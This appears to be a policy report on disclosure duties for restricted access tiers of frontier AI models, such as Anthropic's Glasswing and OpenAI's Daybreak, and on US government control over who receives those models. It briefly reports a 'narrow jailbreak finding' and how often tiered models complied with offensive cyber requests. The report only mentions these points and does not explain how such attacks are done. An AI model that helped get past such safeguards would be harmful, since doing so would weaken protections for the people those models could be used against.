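# Disclosure obligations for restricted access to the strongest AI models

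## What access tiers are, and what could be disclosed about them

Since April 2026, companies have released several of the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models first, or only, to organisations that the developer or the US government selected. A disclosure obligation here would be a legal duty to reveal who has access, what rules they got it under, or what they agreed to in return.

Companies usually restrict these models because they are dual-use, meaning useful both for legitimate purposes and for causing serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software can help a bank repair its systems or help a thief break into them. Frontier models are those at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A model's provider is the company that develops it and decides how to offer it. A provider can offer the same model at several levels, called access tiers. A restricted-access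 programme gives selected users a model that the public cannot use, or a version with fewer safeguards.

### How access can differ

Tiers differ in who may use the model, which version and safeguards they get, how early they get access, what they pay, how much they may use it, and what conditions they accept.

Anthropic, an American provider, sells one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, calls them "the same underlying model". Fable has safeguards that block or limit its work in risky areas of cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic reserves Mythos for organisations it has vetted. It is hard to tell from outside how much the safeguards limit Fable. The two score almost the same on a test of scientific research (74.6% and 75.3%), but Anthropic publishes only the Mythos score for the cybersecurity tests.

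OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, divides access for security work into finer tiers under the name Daybreak. According to its help page, users without approval get standard safeguards. Some models refuse fewer requests from users approved for Daybreak Blue, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra does so only for organisations with Daybreak Red. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires another approval in addition to Red. Individuals can apply for Blue but not for Red.

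Access tiers can differ mainly in timing. In June 2026 OpenAI offered its new model GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, quotes the company as expecting "broader availability in the coming weeks". The Daybreak page now lists the same model, with standard safeguards, for users without special approval. Even a few weeks may matter a good deal in cybersecurity, where defenders with early access can repair flaws before attackers have the same tool.

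Access tiers also differ in more familiar ways, by price and volume. Anthropic charges for Mythos 5.2 by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads (input) or writes (output). A million tokens cost at least $8 as input and $40 as output, and a faster mode costs twice as much. Providers also cap use. For example, Anthropic let customers on its more expensive subscriptions use up to half of their weekly allowance on the earlier model Fable 5.

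As a condition of access, Anthropic retains Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, for safety monitoring. OpenAI allows users to run Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and forbids them to pass it on to their own customers.

Many access tiers depend only on what the customer pays. OpenAI's *Rate limits* page for software developers lists three paid usage tiers, Build, Launch and Grow, and customers move up automatically once their total purchases reach a threshold. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 on your plan* explains that Pro subscribers can use Fable models if they buy extra credits. In both cases, customers can read the requirements beforehand. For Daybreak, however, OpenAI warns that a purchase alone does not guarantee access. Someone at the company must approve it, and outsiders cannot see how that person decides. Whether access depends on this kind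 of discretion is the best practical test for distinguishing a restricted-access programme from a paid plan.

*Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on generative AI, separates release, meaning whether a system is available and to whom, from access, which also depends on resources, how usable the system is and what it is good for. In that wider sense, a small charity that cannot afford the tokens has no access, even though nobody refused it.

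### Who receives restricted access

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI (Royal United Services Institute), distinguishes access by governments, independent evaluators and cyber defenders. Commercial customers are a fourth group.

Governments want to examine models for dangers, preferably before release, and Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 set up a voluntary US procedure for doing so. Governments also use the models themselves. By June 2026, Anthropic had extended access to its restricted model to more than 200 companies and governments, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

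Independent evaluators test models on behalf of providers or the public. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, name several, including METR, which measures AI's ability to carry out substantial tasks, and Apollo Research, which looks for models that covertly pursue their own aims. An evaluator with black-box access can only question the model and read its answers. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives full access, including to the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. An evaluator may therefore see far more than any paying customer, so a leak from an evaluator could do more damage.

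Evaluators also depend on the companies they judge for access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, partly so that auditors wouldn't fear losing access after an unflattering finding.

Cyber defenders and other researchers use the model for protective or scientific work. Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber serve the defenders, and Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists. Commercial customers want the model for their own products and operations. These groups overlap. Axios describes security vendors scrambling to get frontier AI into their products. Such a vendor is both a defender and a commercial customer, and its rivals may still be waiting for access. A count of recipients that lists the vendor only as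 a defender would hide the fact that access could give it an advantage over those rivals.

A provider's own staff form a further tier, usually the first to get access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the use of AI systems within the companies that develop them. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, prefer to define it by task, counting any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can use the model too. Their list of things to disclose includes the approximate number of employees with access, their seniority and any access tiers among them.

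### From staged release to differential access

The practice predates current models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (weights). The company feared that people would use the larger versions to produce fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI then released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Between releases, the company monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct cases of it. Four research partners, all at universities or institutes, also studied GPT-2 for OpenAI.

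Staged release of this sort only postpones the moment when anyone can download the model, after which nobody can recall it. The provider can also lose control of the schedule. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights leaked 12 days after Stability AI first offered it as a hosted service in 2022.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that providers should ask how people may use a model rather than which files to publish. Under structured access, the model stays on the provider's servers and users reach it through an interface. This gives the provider two kinds of control. Use controls determine who may do what with the model and when, and can include tiers for different kinds of user and limits on the number of queries. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model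 to escape the use controls. Shevlane's early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered to approved users through an online interface. Shevlane classed GPT-2 as selective disclosure rather than structured access, because anyone who had the files could change them.

All the restricted-access programmes of 2026 described above are structured access in this sense, so they are open to an objection that Shevlane raised. Structured access gives providers power over who may use a technology, though they may have a commercial interest in the decision and may not have to account for it. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for access. Two years later, they had not done so. Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, called companies' access decisions "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation".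 They noted that OpenAI's safety framework mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for what made a party trusted. They proposed that each company publish a policy with commitments on when it would grant or revoke access for particular groups.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, then turned the question from keeping attackers out to getting defenders in. Its report *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) uses the term differential access for a deliberate effort to shape who gets advanced cyber capabilities so that defenders gain an advantage. The case for it is that refusing everyone does not disarm attackers, who may use open models just behind the frontier, steal a stronger one or build their own. Defenders who obey the rules would simply go without. The report describes three approaches, which run from loose to strict as the capabilities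 become more dangerous:

- *Promote Access* suits lower-risk capabilities. The provider opens them widely and may pay or otherwise encourage defenders to adopt them.
- *Manage Access* suits the middle range. The provider checks identities, controls which functions each user gets and gives priority to defenders whose work protects others, such as software suppliers.
- *Deny by Default* suits the highest risks. Only a select few defenders get in, after rigorous vetting and under continuous monitoring. At the extreme, nobody but the developer and governments has the model.

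In one of the report's examples of Manage Access, many security researchers get monitored access to tools that can write working attacks. In its example of Deny by Default, an operator such as a government keeps the model almost to itself and runs simulated attacks on other organisations as a service to them. The approaches can be mixed, and the choice depends on the defender as well as the model. Providers are to weigh an organisation's maturity, meaning its ability to use the capability securely, and how critical the organisation is to the cybersecurity of others or to society. Both are matters of judgement, and a provider and a rejected applicant could easily disagree about them.

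A newer proposal, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), applies a similar gradient to AI in general. It would allow anonymous use of deliberately limited models in education, require users of stronger models to register, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations whose activity the provider logs in full. The provider would therefore know a great deal about its recipients, but whether anyone else should have that information is a separate question.

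### What is disclosed, and to whom

Any disclosure obligation must specify what the provider reveals and to whom. It can cover five kinds of information, and providers have already published examples of most of them.

| What | What it would contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | The standards for granting, refusing or withdrawing access | OpenAI lists identity and trust checks, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely |
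| Procedure | How to apply, who decides, and what a refused applicant can do | Enterprises apply for Daybreak inside the product, and an administrator has to submit the request |
| Recipients | The organisations that have access | Solaiman and colleagues name the four GPT-2 partners |
| Terms | Price, version, safeguards and conditions of use | OpenAI published a generic version of its GPT-2 partner agreement |
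| Results | What recipients did with the model, and what went wrong | OpenAI attached research by two GPT-2 partners to its report |

Criteria disclosure covers both the rules and the procedure for granting access. Recipient disclosure names the organisations that receive access. Aggregate disclosure is a milder form of recipient disclosure that gives totals, such as the number of recipients in each sector or country, without names.

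The audience may be the public, a regulator, a legislature or the applicants. A regulator can hold a confidential register, a full list of recipients and terms that only it or another authorised body may see. Applicants may need only the rules and the reasons for their own refusal. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) match types of safety information to audiences. Details of upcoming training runs go only to governments because they are commercially sensitive. Evidence of dangerous capabilities also goes to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. Customer screening is in this more widely shared category, but the scheme does not include the general public as an audience. Charnock and colleagues would similarly divide information about internal use, giving the public a summary and regulators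 or trusted third parties the sensitive detail.

The word "transparency" covers all of these kinds of disclosure. Suppose a provider admits 200 organisations to a restricted model and turns down a regional hospital group, and a new law requires it to be transparent about access. If the provider published only its criteria, the hospitals would know what they lacked, but a journalist could not find out whether the provider's investors had been admitted. If it filed a confidential register instead, a regulator could look for favouritism, but the hospitals would learn nothing. If it published all 200 names, the journalist could check for investors, but criminals would also learn whose login details to steal.

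## What AI companies disclose about their own restricted-access programmes

Companies publish a good deal about how to apply for their restricted models but very little about who was given access. A regional hospital group, for example, can now read in some detail what Anthropic expects of applicants for Claude Mythos 5.2, but it cannot find out which other hospitals have the model or how many Anthropic turned away.

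Companies have published enough about five programmes to compare them. Anthropic runs two for cybersecurity. The first, Project Glasswing, began in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes its members as organisations whose software a great many people depend on. Other security teams can apply to the second, whose rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. OpenAI also runs two programmes. Daybreak is its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, and the other is for life scientists, with terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Google opened Fairwind in September, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* outlines the conditions.

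The table is based on the latest versions of the companies' programme pages, contracts and announcements. Prices are in dollars per million input tokens and per million output tokens.

| Programme | Criteria | Procedure | Named recipients | Price | Conditions of use | Withdrawal | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Project Glasswing (August 2026) | General rationale | Not stated | Some launch partners | $25 and $125 for Mythos Preview | Security requirements, without details | Not stated | Not stated |
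| Anthropic: Cyber Verification Program, including Mythos 5.2 (December 2026) | Detailed, by tier | Online application, with target times | None | $8 and $40 for Mythos 5.2 | Detailed | For policy violations, at Anthropic's sole discretion | Not stated; may reapply after seven days |
| OpenAI: Daybreak, including GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | Four broad factors | Online application, no target time | None listed | Not on the programme page | Detailed | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without refund | None, as of August |
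| Google DeepMind: Fairwind (November 2026) | Priority groups only | Through a Google Cloud account team | Total of more than 650, some shown by logo | Not stated | In outline | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI: biology research (undated) | General requirements | Online application, no target time | None | Not stated | Detailed | At OpenAI's sole discretion, without refund | Not stated |

### Criteria and procedure

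Anthropic's criteria for its Cyber Verification Program are the most detailed of the five. The programme has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real, and both individuals and organisations can apply. Red Team Access is for organisations that test systems by attacking them with the owner's permission. Specialized Access is for the few that do this to flight systems, power grids or the networks banks use to pay each other. Anthropic caps approved users at 75 in the Red Team tier and 25 in the Specialized tier.

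A hospital group would probably need only Defense Access. It would have to verify its identity as a business, describe its security work, and attest that staff log in with more than a password and that it replaces its API keys (the codes its software uses to reach the model) at least every seven days. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. The security requirements become stricter on 15 December, a date Anthropic announced in advance so that members could prepare.

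Anthropic wants applicants for Red Team Access to provide evidence it can check independently. A testing firm can offer a recent credit in the CVE catalogue, the public register of software flaws, or an accreditation from a body such as CREST. A smaller firm without such credentials must show, among other things, that it has at least two testers with recognised certificates and has done recent work for a client. A rejected firm can therefore make a reasonable guess at what it lacked, but Anthropic warns that matching one of these descriptions doesn't guarantee approval. High demand has also made reviews slower than the two-week target, and Anthropic does not explain which applications it reviews first.

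OpenAI's four factors for Daybreak are so broad that OpenAI did not need to reword them when it replaced all the programme's tiers. In June, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, approved users could get GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards or, in some cases, a specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. By November the programme had two new tiers and about a dozen models. One factor is the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more widely, but a hospital could not tell from this whether protecting its own patients counts.

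The Daybreak tier an applicant gets greatly affects what the model will do for them. When OpenAI launched Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in August, it tested how often its models would comply with requests for advanced offensive work, such as getting round a login or chaining several flaws into one attack. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI designed the test, which measures refusals more than skill. Even so, if a register recorded only "Daybreak", a regulator would learn very little about what a recipient could do with the model.

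The tiers also change faster than the announcements about them. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said that advanced cybersecurity work would go first to "a group of testers" and then to Daybreak Blue users. In late November, Blue users still had Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, only with standard safeguards. Anyone relying on the earlier announcement would have been wrong about which users could do what.

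Google tells applicants less. Google DeepMind promises to respond to eligible partners who meet its criteria but does not list the criteria, though it mentions background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, gives priority to governments and national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, and companies whose technology millions of others rely on. Applicants must go through their Google Cloud account team, and Google directs anyone without one to instructions for becoming a customer. Applicants therefore need a commercial relationship with Google before the security review. This may be only an administrative convenience, but a hospital that uses another company's cloud would have reason to ask whether it is.

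### Conditions, withdrawal and appeal

Google and OpenAI both forbid recipients to pass on their access. Anthropic lets approved members use the model to serve customers if they apply separately for each service. Customers may receive a finished report or a patch but may not prompt the model. Google DeepMind requires partners to limit its cyber model to internal security teams and to track which employees use it. OpenAI asks participants in its biology programme to name a person in charge of insider threats and to report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

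The contracts also set out who pays if something goes wrong. Under OpenAI's terms for Trusted Access for Cyber, a customer that breaks the rules must cover OpenAI's costs if a third party makes a claim, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Governments that cannot legally accept this clause are exempt. A small hospital might well hesitate to sign, but it can read the clause before applying for access.

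OpenAI and Anthropic both use the phrase "sole discretion" in their terms on withdrawing access, but they state different grounds. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or end access if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may take any action it thinks necessary to preserve "the safety, security and integrity of the Services or its business". That wording could cover commercial grounds as well as security ones. The customer gets no refund, and I found no duty in the contract to give reasons.

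Anthropic now offers fewer ways to appeal a refusal than it did in July. At that time, its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* had a section on appeals, with a form, and acknowledged that Anthropic expected to decline some eligible applicants by mistake. The current page has no such section. Refused applicants may reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends for those with stronger evidence. Reapplying helps a firm that forgot a certificate, but not one that thinks Anthropic misjudged its original application. Anthropic's guidance on identity checks does mention reviewing appeals, so people who fail that step may still be able to appeal.

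In August, Daybreak verification allowed no retries or appeals, and support staff could not overturn or explain a result, according to OpenAI's troubleshooting page. The page also describes a case where an appeal might be useful. OpenAI found a fault in its verification process and removed access from the individual Daybreak Blue users it affected. It apologised and invited them to reapply, but did not guarantee that they would regain access.

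### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and named some of the partners. *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its...* (Nolan, 2026) lists three of them, and *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) adds Nvidia and Google. More than 40 other organisations also got the model, bringing the total to roughly 50, so the public knew the names of about one in five.

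The list price for partners was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to Quartz (2026), about three times what Mythos 5.2 costs now. However, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) mentions credits for the open-source security foundations in the programme. A published price is therefore weak evidence of what any particular recipient paid.

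In May a dispute arose over a nondisclosure agreement that had kept partners' findings inside the programme, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, and smaller banks running the same software relied on partners like it to tell them about flaws. On 18 May Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, released a letter urging Anthropic to let partners warn others. News that Anthropic had agreed came the same day.

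In the days before the letter was published, Anthropic told partners they could now share findings with regulators, other companies, open-source maintainers and the public. The letter's publication therefore did not cause the change, although earlier pressure may have. Gottheimer asked OpenAI to do the same in its own programme. The contract affected the smaller banks even though they had not signed it. Disclosure of its terms would have shown them the restriction from the start, but a list of recipients would not have.

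Axios reported in June that organisations without access to Mythos Preview had spent two months privately lobbying Anthropic for it. Anthropic was still working on a formal programme for deciding who should have its restricted models, and had given no date for it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, based in more than 15 countries. The expansion added the power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware sectors. Anthropic said a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible reason for choosing an organisation, but applicants could not use it to determine whether they qualify. Outsiders cannot reproduce the estimate, and because it applies only to "most" members, Anthropic presumably admitted some for other reasons.

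Anthropic named none of the 150 in its announcement, and had by then named roughly one in twenty of the programme's 200 or so members. Other names came from press reports and from the recipients themselves. SiliconANGLE cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had received access. Mozilla revealed that Mythos had found 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Companies in the Cyber Verification Program sometimes announce their own membership, as one security vendor did (Lagonsin, 2026, *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*). These names belong to recipients that journalists found interesting or that wanted publicity, so they are a poor guide to the membership as a whole.

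Anthropic has disclosed more about results. By June it had reported that the initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. The total suggests that the programme was useful, but readers cannot judge from it whether different partners would have found more flaws or fixed them sooner.

Since August it has also become harder to say who has access. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans can use Claude Security to have Mythos 5 scan their code. They get a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but cannot ask the model their own questions. Anthropic is also working with security vendors to build Mythos into the vendors' products. A hospital could therefore benefit from the model through its vendor without being counted as a recipient.

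Anthropic published its criteria for access to Mythos under the Cyber Verification Program on 6 October, six months after Glasswing began. These were its most detailed access rules, but the first partners had already had those six months to repair their software, the longest head start Anthropic gave.

### Access for scientists

The life-science programmes are also selective, and their entry rules have changed quickly. According to R&D World, Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program was open only to selected US organisations by invitation in September. Anthropic had been setting it up with the US government. By the time Mythos 5.2 came out, Anthropic was telling life scientists they could apply.

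OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences research. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, organisations need a business contract to request access, not just a subscription, and academic laboratories at US universities have a separate plan. When OpenAI introduced the model, it named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific among the customers it was working with. So providers are willing to name recipients when they can choose which ones to name and those recipients don't object.

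The one systematic study of such documents concerns academic access. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, collected 15 programmes that offer researchers AI models or the computing power to run them, as they stood on 19 September 2026. Ten qualified for the study because they offered AI resources to academic or nonprofit researchers, published their terms, and were still taking applications or planned to do so again. AI companies ran six of the ten, a US public agency ran one, and universities or consortia ran three.

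Lavinda wrote a codebook with ten questions, such as who may apply, how long access lasts and who is liable for misuse. The questions were then answered twice for each programme from saved copies of its documents, both times with the help of AI models. Each pass was done without access to the other's answers. Where the answers differed, Lavinda reported both figures.

| Finding | First pass | Second pass |
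|---|---|---|
| States at least one eligibility condition | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Reports no measure of use or outcomes | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Does not state who is liable | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Does not establish a clear path from award to use | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Both passes found just three hidden requirements across all ten programmes. Lavinda had expected many, such as paperwork that only a university could complete. A researcher could usually learn how to gain access, but often not how long it would last, who would be responsible for the students using it, or whether the university had to approve it first.

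The last row of the table deserves less weight than the others because it combines confirmed obstacles with possible and unclear ones, and because the two passes gave the same detailed answer for only five of the ten programmes. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.275 for this question and 1 for the question of how long access lasts.

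Lavinda also tracked one award through a US university, having received it as a researcher there. The award gave a laboratory 25 places on a shared AI workspace. University policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools, so Lavinda asked whether the planned use was acceptable. The system issued a ticket, but eighteen days later nobody had sent a substantive reply. A provider could therefore count access as granted while the recipient still lacked permission to use it, although one participant's account cannot establish how often this happens.

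Most of the ten programmes hand out credits or subscriptions, and researchers who don't get them can often buy access to the same model. Only the Life Sciences Verification Program closely resembles the restricted programmes for cybersecurity. Lavinda found that its access normally lasts a year, or about six months for high-risk work. Neither pass turned up any published measure of what recipients did with that access. Unusually, Anthropic specifies in some detail what members of the Cyber Verification Program must do after admission, but it too publishes nothing about outcomes.

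Anthropic's programme of credits for scientific projects, also among the ten, has a clearer selection rule than any of the cybersecurity schemes. Under the official rules, Anthropic scores the eligible applications, checks them for biological risk and gives credits to those with the highest scores, and its decisions are final. But an unsuccessful scientist would need to see the scores to know whether Anthropic had followed the rule.

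### How providers actually choose

None of these documents records an actual decision. The companies running the five programmes in the first table do not report how many organisations applied, how many they refused or how long applicants waited. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether small hospitals are refused more often than large software firms or apply less often.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether Anthropic chose its partners for good reasons or out of favouritism. Amazon and Google, both investors in Anthropic, were among the first Glasswing partners. Both also maintain software that a huge number of people depend on, so they would probably have qualified under any reasonable criteria. Borderline cases are harder to judge, and Anthropic has not named most of those organisations. Checking for favouritism would require comparing them with similar organisations that Anthropic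 left out.

Companies also make exceptions. OpenAI does not accept applications for Daybreak Red from individuals, but says some may have access "as an exception". Anthropic normally requires members of its Cyber Verification Program to let it retain their data, but exempts some organisations. These exceptions may be justified, but the public rules describe only the standard case, and an organisation with a large contract may be able to negotiate terms that a smaller one never hears about.

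Anthropic works with the US government to review every application for Specialized Access, but does not explain whether officials can veto an applicant or only give advice.

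## What happened when the US government began choosing who gets access

Until June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI decided for themselves who could use their restricted models. That summer, the US government took over a large part of that decision and published even less about its choices than the companies had about theirs.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026) on 2 June. The White House had pulled an earlier version only weeks before, when technology leaders had already assembled for the signing, according to *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026). The final text is public.

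Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to set up two things. One was a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials. Agencies share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but a hospital or a bank has no right to know which models are covered.

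The other was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

1. The developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as covered.
2. If it does, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, which get the model early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners, though some news reports described them as a wait before public release. Section 3 does not limit how long the partners may then have exclusive access to the model. The order gives no criteria for choosing partners beyond the general aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. It also does not specify who prevails if the developer and the government disagree, or require anyone to publish the partners'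 names.

Under its final clause, section 3 does not authorise a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models, so a developer can stay out of the framework without breaking the order. But the clause limits only section 3. The government kept its other powers over AI companies, and the Commerce Department used one ten days later.

The government had already tested models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models, and that those agreements did not provide for public transparency either. The bigger change was that officials would now help choose the companies' customers.

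Section 2 of the order looks more promising for the regional hospital group in the earlier examples. It calls for guidance to make cybersecurity tools easier to get, "including, where appropriate, covered frontier models", and names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that should benefit. However, the order creates no enforceable rights, so a hospital that never got access could not sue under it.

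### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The ban included foreign employees working inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, according to a U.S. Senate (2026) letter that five Democrats sent to the administration in August. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says that Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply and that the government had never before used this export-control power to control access to an AI model.

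Everyone could see that the models were gone, but the department did not disclose the national security concern it cited as the reason. According to the senators, the concern was later described as a "narrow jailbreak finding", meaning that someone had found a limited way around a model's safeguards.

Outside experts had little information. Alex Stamos of Stanford University, who is also an executive at an AI security company, had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon. Stamos found that Fable posed no risk beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, as ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reports. Stamos may well have been right, but nobody outside the government could compare that judgement with the government's evidence.

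Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private. On 26 June, Mythos 5, the less restricted model, came back for a limited set of "trusted partners" that government agencies had designated. The government published neither their names nor the criteria for choosing them. Fable 5, which Anthropic had pitched as the safer version, was still offline, so the general public had no access to either model. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both.

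These partners were selected under a different power, not through the executive order's framework, which agencies had not finished writing. Officials were already using the order's term for the selection.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI ended up in a similar position without any public order against it. It announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, at the administration's request. The government had approved about 20 customers, and OpenAI named none of them. OpenAI said publicly that it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default", and that the model had not crossed OpenAI's own risk threshold.

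Outsiders could therefore learn that a list existed and roughly how long it was. But a company that wanted access and wasn't on the list could not tell whether OpenAI had never proposed it or the government had rejected it.

The Commerce Department used a legal power against Anthropic, so there was at least a directive that Congress or a court could demand to see. OpenAI agreed to a request, and a law that required officials to publish only their formal orders would not have covered that request.

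### Gold Eagle, and who was deciding

By early July, the government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models, including who could have access to them. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) attributes this to the Financial Times.

On 14 July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that section 2 of the executive order had called for. The order made it responsible for coordinating the search for flaws, checking that they are real and deciding which to repair first. According to the press release, it had already begun taking in flaws from across industries. The White House did not say which companies were taking part, on what terms, or what the programme's legal basis was, as Protect Democracy complained.

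On 17 July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays the report and describes Gold Eagle as the channel for these decisions, although Gold Eagle officially deals with flaws and does not hand out models. The partner lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. The White House responded that participation was voluntary.

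Both accounts can be true, because a company may be free to stay out of the arrangement but need approval for its customers once it joins. It is less clear how free companies were to stay out. Anthropic had just lost two models at ninety minutes' notice, and a source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the later framework relied on companies that wanted to be in the government's "good graces". In July, outsiders had only anonymous sources and a brief official denial to go on, but evidence that emerged in October supports at least part of CNBC's account.

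Gold Eagle also depends on Congress. Companies that share information about flaws appear to rely on legal protections in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which were due to expire on 30 September. A senior official acknowledged that without renewal, "this effort is fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) used this remark to argue that the request for records was urgent, because Congress was about to decide whether to extend the law without having seen Gold Eagle's terms. The Senate had passed an extension to 11 December, and in early September Protect Democracy expected the House to agree.

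### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that agencies had completed the voluntary framework on time, but it would not reveal the contents. Policymakers had expected to see details because the order classified the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*).

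Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, but they apparently did not see details of the final version until officials presented it at the White House on 4 August. Meta and Nvidia also attended. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

What the public knows about the contents comes mostly from people briefed at those meetings, who spoke to reporters without giving their names. Axios' *Scoop* lists the main points:

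- A covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models, which anyone can download, are outside the framework.
- During the government's 30 days, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits its own employees' access and logs who uses it.
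- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to release. These details are plausible, and a source told Nolan much the same. But a leaked summary is a poor basis for a company's legal planning, especially one that leaves the two most important terms undefined.

Smaller developers had particular reason to want the framework published. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* pointed out that companies without a briefing might have to decide whether to opt in without knowing what the framework contained. Developers of open models weren't sure whether they could submit a model at all. Being left out might spare them some trouble with officials, but Nolan reports a fear that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved".

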